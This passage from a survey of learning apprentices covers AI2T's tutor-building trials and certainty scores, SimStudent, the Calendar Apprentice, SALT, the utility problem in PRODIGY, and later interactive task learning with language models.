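A program that solves every problem can still be a bad tutor. For example, it may work through an addition problem in one fixed order and reject a student who writes the carried 1 before the digit below. Weitekamp and colleagues therefore measured completeness, the share of situations in which a tutor accepts every correct next step and no incorrect one. In their test problems, a program that knew only one solution path could score at most 55%.

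Ten students of educational technology used the Apprentice Learner to build a tutor for three-digit addition, and nine of them also tried example-tracing. Their average completeness was 85% with the Apprentice Learner and 20% with example-tracing, in about 40 minutes each. The 85% comes from testing the learned rules, but the 20% is the share of the planned recordings and formulas that a participant had finished. A teacher with 20% of the recordings could use those problems in class, while the gaps in an Apprentice Learner tutor that is 85% complete might appear in any problem.

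None of the participants reached 100%, although most believed they had. They found it hard to know when to stop, and some graded only the first of the steps the program proposed.

### How AI2T estimates its certainty

AI2T uses a when-learning method called STAND. STAND keeps a large set of conditions that fit the teacher's answers well, much like a version space, instead of choosing just one. Its certainty about a step depends on how much those conditions agree.

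Suppose the teacher has approved adding the numerators in 2/7 + 3/7 and 1/7 + 3/7 and rejected it in 1/2 + 1/3. At least three conditions fit:

- the denominators are equal
- the first denominator is 7
- the second numerator is 3

The problem 3/7 + 3/7 meets all three conditions for the step, so certainty is high. Certainty is low for 1/5 + 2/5, which meets only the first. If the teacher approved the step there, that would eliminate the other two conditions. The teacher can therefore also use low scores to choose which kinds of problem to try next.

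AI2T displays a score beside each proposed step, from −100% (certainly wrong) to 100% (certainly right). In simulations with an ideal teacher, steps with a score of 100% were correct at least 99.8% of the time. Lower scores are less reliable. A screenshot in the AI2T paper shows two wrong steps with scores of 97%. For addition, changes in the score were wrong more often than right during the first 60 training problems, which is far more problems than a teacher would normally give. That simulation left out another new component of AI2T, process-learning, so the full system may do better.

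Process-learning groups steps into subtasks, as VEXED's rules did with circuits. It initially allows only the teacher's order and relaxes this restriction when the teacher demonstrates alternatives. Earlier programs had to learn the order from repeated corrections. In simulated training on addition, average completeness after 20 problems was 99.7% with process-learning and 85.5% without it.

### Trials with AI2T

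Weitekamp and colleagues tested AI2T with two groups of ten people, mostly graduate students. The first group used a version without process-learning and with a less convenient interface. The table includes the 2020 study for comparison:

| Program and task | Tutors at 100% | Median completeness | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice Learner, addition | 0 of 10 | 92% | 41 min |
| First AI2T, simplified addition | 3 of 10 | 95% | about 30 min |
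| First AI2T, fractions | 2 of 8 | 89% | 32 min |
| Second AI2T, addition | 8 of 10 | 100% | 22 min |
| Second AI2T, fractions | 5 of 10 | 99% | 22 min |

This is clear progress, especially since six of the ten people in the last group were non-programmers. It's unclear how much process-learning contributed, because the interface changed at the same time and the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. The second version probably saved a lot of grading by treating the four steps of converting two fractions as one unordered group. A student can do those steps in 4! = 24 orders, and people in the first group tried to grade all of them.

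Some tutors were much worse than the averages suggest. Two people in the second group built fraction tutors with completeness of about 40% because they made teaching mistakes and never found them. Even 99% is not quite good enough for unsupervised use. If 30 students each do 20 problems with six steps per problem, the tutor could misjudge about 36 of the 3,600 steps.

Five of the ten participants noticed the certainty scores without being told about them, and four used them to decide when to stop teaching. Three of those four built complete tutors for both tasks, compared with two of the other six. One participant said that without the scores they "definitely would have stopped teaching it earlier". The groups are too small to show that the scores caused the difference. The scores concern when a rule applies, so they offer little protection against a wrong formula that the teacher has accepted.

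Comparing 22 minutes with 200 to 300 hours of programming would greatly exaggerate the time saved, because the participants received a finished interface and a suitable function library and wrote no conceptual hints. Also, no programmers built the same tutors by hand for comparison. *Apprentice Tutor Builder* (2024) describes a platform of the same name that also includes a drag-and-drop tool for making the interface. The 14 instructors who tried it liked how quickly they could teach the program, but often wanted more time-saving features.

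### When the library lacks a function

All these programs depend on having the right functions. Suppose a teacher adds 1/4 and 1/6 and writes 12 as the common denominator because it is the least common multiple of 4 and 6. If the library has only basic arithmetic, the program can still explain the 12 as 6 × (1 + 1), the second denominator times the sum of the numerators. For 3/4 + 1/6, the common denominator is again 12, and now 3 × 4 fits. The program would collect accidental formulas without detecting that a function was missing. If no formula fitted, the failure would be a sign of the gap, but the program would still have no general formula to learn.

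A missing test can also make a rule less accurate. When Matsuda and colleagues removed SimStudent's test for whether an expression can be simplified, one rule's accuracy fell from 100% to 84% because the program substituted a cruder condition. In the 2014 experiment, the researchers accidentally left out the test for whether the previous step combined like terms. With feedback, SimStudent partly made up for this by learning that the previous step must not be an addition or a subtraction. It still made errors with that skill, but about a sixth as many as the version that only watched.

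Someone therefore has to write the missing functions and tests, which for SimStudent meant programming in Java. This brings back some of the work that demonstration was supposed to remove. Weitekamp and colleagues proposed having a language model write the functions and tests, and checking the code against the teacher's demonstrations. The model would probably suggest the least common multiple immediately, but the demonstrations might not expose a wrong function. For a problem with denominators 3 and 4, a function that multiplies them also gives 12. A tutor using that function would later reject a student's correct denominator of 12 for 1/4 + 1/6 and require 24.

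### Rules and language models

A language model could also grade students directly. The AI2T paper argued against this in 2024 because nothing guarantees that the model will grade every step correctly, and a plausible mistake could teach students something false. Language models have since become much better at mathematics, so this objection is weaker for school arithmetic. Explicit rules still have an advantage because a teacher can test them before class and know that they will grade the same step the same way every time.

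Some recent work uses language models alongside the rules. A 2025 paper listed on Georgia Tech's *Apprentice Tutors* page, for example, is about using them to write personalized feedback for students. Other researchers are still improving how programs learn explicit rules. *Structure-Mapping-Guided Self-Explanation for Learning Mathematical Procedures* (2026) focuses on how-learning and produces candidate formulas that a person can inspect. *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling* (2026) keeps problem-solving knowledge in a form that people can examine and change.

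The main objection to this approach is its narrow range. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes SimStudent and the Apprentice Learner as interpretable, but finds that they need a lot of hand-built structure and scale poorly to open-ended subjects. For example, a small set of boxes and functions can't explain each sentence of an essay.

It is less clear whether language models or programs like SimStudent learn more like real students, which matters to researchers who use simulated students to try out lessons. SimStudent and its successors have reproduced the rate at which real students improve, without being fitted to those students' data. According to *TutorGym* (2025), which introduced a common test environment for AI tutors and simulated students, nobody had yet directly compared language models with these programs on this measure.

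## Why learning apprentices rarely left the laboratory

AI2T's trials, with ten people in each group, were larger than most tests of learning apprentices. For the main systems, the most demanding documented use was:

| System | Who used it | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| VEXED, without LEAP | About ten teams of students | One homework assignment |
| LEAP | Its developers | Experiment against hand-written rules |
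| DISCIPLE, 1980s versions | Its developers | Demonstrations |
| Disciple-COA | Four army officers | One day of teaching after training |
| DISCIPLE for centres of gravity | Army War College students | Regular course |
| ODYSSEUS | One physician | Two training cases |
| PROTOS | An expert audiologist | 226 clinic cases |
| CAP | A secretary | Daily work from June 1991 |
| EAGER and SMARTedit | Seven and six people | User studies |
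| FlashFill | Excel users | Commercial product since 2013 |

Three of these programs reached regular use: the centre-of-gravity version of DISCIPLE, FlashFill, and CAP (the Calendar Apprentice). None of them learned by explaining its users' steps during that use. The War College students used a version of DISCIPLE that its developers had already taught, while CAP and FlashFill generalized from examples without a domain theory.

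LEAP may never have had outside users. The group planned to try it with students in a chip-design course, but the students used VEXED for their homework. LEAP was still unfinished when the developers reported on the homework in 1987, and it is unclear whether a later class used it. In 1993, eight years after the first paper, Mahadevan and colleagues still described their work as exploring whether learning apprentices were feasible.

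### The Calendar Apprentice

CAP, which its developers called the first learning apprentice in routine use, helped a secretary at Carnegie Mellon University manage a faculty member's meetings. In *Personal learning apprentices*, Mitchell (1991) argued that such personal assistants were impractical because their knowledge bases cost too much to build and maintain. Nobody would pay a programmer to write a rule about when one professor likes to see students, because only one office can use it, whereas every chip designer can use a rule for building an AND gate.

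When the secretary added a meeting to the calendar, CAP suggested details such as its length and location. The secretary accepted each suggestion or typed something else, and the finished entry became a training example. LEAP's designers had proposed the same cycle, but CAP learned by induction from past meetings instead of explaining each entry.

One of its methods was to build decision trees, which sort examples by one feature at a time. Suppose the calendar contains 16 meetings, half of them 30 minutes long and half 60. The program looks for the feature that best separates the two groups, using entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share *p* of the meetings in a group last an hour, its entropy is

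*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

An even mixture has an entropy of 1 bit, and a group with only one kind of meeting has 0. Suppose the 16 meetings divide as follows:

| Feature | If yes | If no | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a student | 7 long, 1 short | 1 long, 7 short | 0.54 |
| Before noon | 5 long, 3 short | 3 long, 5 short | 0.95 |

Knowing whether the meeting is with a student reduces the entropy much more, so the program splits on that feature. It can then turn the branches into rules, such as suggesting 60 minutes for a meeting with a student. The professor may allow an hour because students bring drafts to discuss, or because the department expects it. CAP can make a good suggestion either way, but it can't predict that the hour will be unnecessary during a month when no student has a draft.

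In early experiments, CAP's learned rules performed about as well as hand-written ones for the two meeting features Mitchell had tested. This matters because no programmer had to write the learned rules. But hand-written rules are likely to guess wrong often for some parts of a calendar, so matching them there is a modest standard. For example, a meeting's start time depends on when the other person is free, which the professor's past meetings don't show.

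A calendar assistant can be useful even with low accuracy. Suppose typing a value takes four seconds, accepting a suggestion takes one, and rejecting it and typing the right value takes five. With accuracy *a*, the average time is *a* + 5(1 − *a*) seconds, which is less than four whenever *a* is above 25%. A circuit apprentice can tolerate far fewer errors because a faulty rule could ruin a chip.

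Mitchell planned to give copies of CAP to more people to see whether it could adapt to different individuals. By 1994 it had more than one user, about five user-years of experience and several thousand learned rules. CAP updated its rules as it learned from new meetings, so nobody had to rewrite them when a user's habits changed.

### The cost of the first theory

Most learning apprentices needed much more preparation than CAP, whose builders had to choose the features of a meeting but not write a theory of why people meet. The Schlumberger researchers entered about 65 beliefs to justify one rule. If rules could not share beliefs, a knowledge base of 1,000 rules would need about 65,000 of them. DISCIPLE's developers had to import a military vocabulary and then extend it.

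The preparation that learning apprentices needed clearly discouraged some uses, but a group of rival tools also needed a lot of preparation and still produced many expert systems. *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models* (Birmingham and Klinker, 1993) reviewed these tools. Each contained a method for solving one type of problem and collected the knowledge that the method needed from an expert. A programmer first had to analyse the type of problem and write the method.

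One of these tools, SALT, built expert systems for design and scheduling. Its method proposes a value for one part of a design, checks it against the constraints, and revises earlier decisions if it violates one. The expert therefore fills in forms about starting values, constraints and remedies. For an elevator, an engineer might enter:

```
starting value   use the smallest motor
constraint       the motor must be able to lift the full car
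remedy           use the next larger motor
```

SALT checks the entries for gaps and contradictions and prompts the engineer to resolve them. A learning apprentice would instead observe the engineer replacing a small motor with a larger one, and would have to infer whether the reason was the weight of the car, its speed or the price of the motor. SALT prompts the engineer for the reason, but the engineer has to state it in general form.

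Birmingham and Klinker list about 20 expert systems built with SALT and five similar tools, for tasks such as configuring elevators, diagnosing faults in a steel-rolling mill and helping physicians follow cancer-treatment protocols. These systems may not have been used for long, but the list suggests that developers would do the work of building a first model if they could reuse it. SALT's method worked both for elevators and for scheduling an engineering department. The Rutgers group reused almost all of VEXED's code for mechanical design, with a different set of rules. LEAP, however, would have needed new laws to prove a mechanical design correct.

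Preparation also continues after the program starts to learn, because someone has to supply any missing terms, as with SimStudent's functions and tests. Webb and Wells pointed out in *Recent progress in machine-expert collaboration for knowledge acquisition* that a program can invent new terms only by combining the ones it already has.

### Slow computers and the expert's time

VEXED's constraint propagation took five to ten minutes per refinement even for a full adder, a circuit with about 20 modules. The developers' first impression was that the time grew slightly more slowly than the size of the circuit. If it had grown in direct proportion, a circuit with 200 modules would have taken 50 to 100 minutes per refinement. These times are for running VEXED as a design tool and don't include LEAP's attempts at proof.

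Slow processing could therefore explain why professional designers did not adopt VEXED in the 1980s, but it is a poor explanation for later decades. If computers doubled in speed every two years, a ten-minute wait would fall to about 20 seconds in ten years, even without better software. The developers also said that their code was far from optimal and much of the work could run in parallel. Larger circuits would have offset some of these gains, since a proof's difficulty can grow much faster than the size of the circuit.

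Expert time was a larger obstacle for DISCIPLE than for LEAP. The War College teams using DISCIPLE spent about 44 minutes of expert time on each rule, whereas LEAP took its examples from work that a designer was doing anyway. CAP also added very little work. It required the least explanation from its users and was the only one of the three to enter daily use, but the programs' subjects were too different for this comparison to establish the cause.

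Webb and Wells thought earlier combinations of machine learning and expert interviews suited sophisticated knowledge engineers better than ordinary experts. Their program, the Knowledge Factory, uses only simple tests on features because they believed beginners would have trouble with first-order logic, which can express relations between objects. This makes its rules easier to read, but they could not include a condition like "the ring fits the chassis" unless someone had already created a feature for it.

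The Knowledge Factory also lets the expert choose among rules that fit the same examples. Suppose a treatment worked for every patient in a sample who was both under 40 and a non-smoker, and failed for every patient who was neither. If the sample includes no other kinds of patient, the program has no basis for preferring any of these rules:

- the patient is under 40
- the patient does not smoke
- the patient is under 40 and does not smoke

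When several rules fit the same examples, an ordinary learning program picks one more or less arbitrarily. The Knowledge Factory also picks one, but the expert can ask for a list of alternatives and replace it. The expert can also require a rule to include or exclude a certain case, or add a missing feature without starting over. These changes take less effort than writing a rule from scratch, but the Knowledge Factory was a proof of concept, and its design alone doesn't show that experts would have used it regularly.

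### When learned rules slow a program down

Learning a correct rule can make a program slower, because the program has to check whether the rule applies even when it doesn't. Researchers call this the utility problem. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1986), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Explanation-Based Learning*, encountered it in PRODIGY, the planning program that later learned by experiment. At the time, they called PRODIGY a learning apprentice. It used explanations to learn control rules, and some of the rules had complicated conditions that were slow to test.

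For a rule that a program tests at every decision, the average benefit per decision is

*U* = *ps* − *c*

where *p* is the share of decisions to which the rule applies, *s* is the time it saves when it does, and *c* is the time needed to test it. Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds but applies to only 2% of decisions, and each test takes 5 milliseconds. Then

*U* = 0.02 × 200 − 5 = −1 millisecond

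The rule is correct and sometimes very helpful, but the program is faster without it. A thousand similar rules would add a second to every decision.

PRODIGY's developers tried to make rules faster to test by simplifying their conditions, which they called compression. If this cut the time for the test from 5 milliseconds to 2, the same rule would save 2 milliseconds per decision on average. *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* describes three mechanisms in PRODIGY for making learned rules worth the time they take to test. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, reported that PRODIGY also evaluated the benefits and drawbacks of what it learned, unlike most earlier explanation-based systems.

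Evaluating each rule separately can still give the wrong answer. Suppose two rules apply to the same 2% of decisions, and each saves the same 200 milliseconds when it applies but takes 3 milliseconds to test on every decision. Either rule alone saves an average of 4 milliseconds per decision, or 1 millisecond after subtracting the testing time. Together they still save only 4 milliseconds, but testing both takes 6, so the pair makes the program slower. ODYSSEUS had a similar problem with medical facts that were individually useful but together led to a wrong diagnosis.

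*COMPOSER* presents a statistical alternative, also built on PRODIGY. It replaces PRODIGY's rough estimates with measurements on randomly drawn training problems, and improves the set of rules step by step. These measurements can require many problems. If a rule saves an average of 1 second per problem, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the uncertainty in the average after *n* problems is about 10/√*n* seconds. It takes 400 problems to reduce this to half a second, which is half the average saving.

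The evidence that learning slows programs down has weaknesses too. Experimenters often stop a program when it reaches a time limit, which can hide the benefit of learning on hard problems. Suppose a planner without learned rules solves 70 problems in 10 seconds each and reaches an 80-second limit on the other 30. Its average time appears to be 31 seconds. If those 30 problems would have taken 800 seconds each, the true average is 247 seconds. A planner with learned rules that solves all 100 in an average of 35 seconds would look slightly slower but be about seven times as fast.

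The utility problem deserved the attention it got in planning, but it probably did not keep LEAP in the laboratory. VEXED had only about 50 rules, and its index found the relevant ones quickly. A human designer also made the choices, so a slightly slower search would hardly have mattered. For designers, the bigger problem with extra rules was having to read a longer list of options. CAP avoided much of the utility problem because it had to suggest only a few details for each meeting, rather than search through long sequences of actions.

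### Competition from statistical learning

During the 1990s, some researchers kept the name "learning apprentice" but stopped trying to explain each step. *WebWatcher* (Armstrong, Freitag and colleagues, 1995) described an apprentice that advised users of Mosaic, an early web browser, on which links were likely to lead to the information they wanted. The program recorded their successful and unsuccessful searches as training data.

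No complete theory could prove that a given web link would lead to a useful page. But browsing produces examples quickly, and a wrong suggestion usually wastes only a click. Statistical learning suits these conditions because a program can tolerate a few misleading examples if it has many others. A chip designer who draws one unusual circuit a week supplies far fewer examples, so a proof that lets the program generalize from one circuit is more valuable in chip design.

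*Learning Interface Agents* applied a similar approach to assistants for ordinary software, including one for scheduling meetings. The assistant learned from observing and imitating its user, from feedback on its mistakes, and from made-up examples. One of its methods was memory-based learning, which compares a new situation with stored ones. For instance, if a user accepted most past invitations to meet with a certain colleague, the program can suggest accepting the next one without an explanation of why the user likes these meetings.

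Even learning that didn't rely on explanations was slow to reach ordinary software. *Getting Better* called learning "conspicuously rare" in the agent software of its day, but essential because no developer can anticipate every user's needs. The difficulty of building domain theories therefore can't account for the whole delay. Users also have to trust their work to an assistant whose behaviour changes, and even the people who liked EAGER were uncomfortable when it took control.

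### Automatic chip design

LEAP also competed with programs that designed circuits automatically. *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to VLSI Design* (1985) described using interactive programs to turn an algorithm into a finished chip design. This approach also relied on an expert system, but its purpose was to do much of the design work rather than to learn from a designer.

The form in which later synthesis programs commonly store logic makes the difference clear. An and-inverter graph represents any Boolean function with two-input AND operations and connections that may invert a signal. LEAP's example, (I1 or I2) and (I3 or I4), becomes

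```
n1     = not(I1) and not(I2)
n2     = not(I3) and not(I4)
output = not(n1) and not(n2)
```

Each line is equivalent to a NOR gate, so the graph has the same structure as the designer's three-gate circuit. VEXED's suggestion, an AND gate fed by two OR gates, produces the same graph. A synthesis program can therefore treat the two designs as one function, then choose the gates by size or delay. It can find the NOR option without observing a designer.

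Automatic synthesis probably reduced the value of a program that learned small Boolean constructions, but this explanation is a later inference. VEXED's developers themselves documented the slow propagation and the limited set of rules. Even with synthesis, an engineer still has to decide what the chip should do and how to trade speed against size.

A broader explanation is that the market for expert systems shrank as businesses turned to relational databases. A company that no longer wanted an expert system had no need for an apprentice to supply its rules. But this explanation is partly circular, because Gruber, in *Knowledge Acquisition*, blamed the decline on the difficulty of acquiring knowledge, which learning apprentices were supposed to remove. Webb and Wells still considered knowledge acquisition a primary bottleneck in the mid-1990s, after two decades of research.

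### The same aims under other names

The idea had more influence than the small number of deployed systems suggests, because researchers continued to pursue it under other names. *Learning Task Knowledge*, by Salvucci, Laird and colleagues, reviews interactive task learning, in which an agent learns a task by interacting with a teacher. The two may communicate in ordinary language, which the early apprentices could barely use. Tom Mitchell, who helped create both LEAP and CAP, coauthored the review.

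Mohan and Laird also used the learning apprentices' method, treating a robot's learning of new tasks as explanation-based learning. The robot combines its domain knowledge with a person's instructions. Suppose someone teaches a robot to put ketchup away by telling it to pick up the bottle, open the fridge, put the bottle inside and close the door. If the robot knows that a closed door blocks access, it can explain why it had to open the fridge. It can then skip this step when the door is already open, whereas a robot that only replayed the recorded steps would repeat it every time.

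Weitekamp and colleagues trace another lineage in education, from an early simulated learner called Sierra through SimStudent and the Apprentice Learner to AI2T. Programs in this lineage have learned dozens of school subjects and skills. It is more a relative of LEAP than a direct descendant, because it began with attempts to simulate how students learn.

In 2026, work close to the original idea still mostly takes place in research trials. For instance, the robot that asked people about features they had neglected learned preferences from 12 participants in an experiment. These programs have far better ways to communicate than their predecessors, but short trials can't show whether people will keep correcting an assistant for months, as the secretary who used CAP did.

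Language models have made the first theory much easier to build. One interactive task learning agent used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to generate possible goals and actions for household tasks. The agent inserted details of the current task into prepared prompts and might get back the suggestion that the ketchup belongs in the fridge. Since the suggestion could be wrong for a particular kitchen, the agent also relied on feedback from its instructor. Newer models contain much more knowledge and make fewer mistakes, but an agent using one still has to be told, or observe, that a particular family keeps its ketchup in a cupboard.
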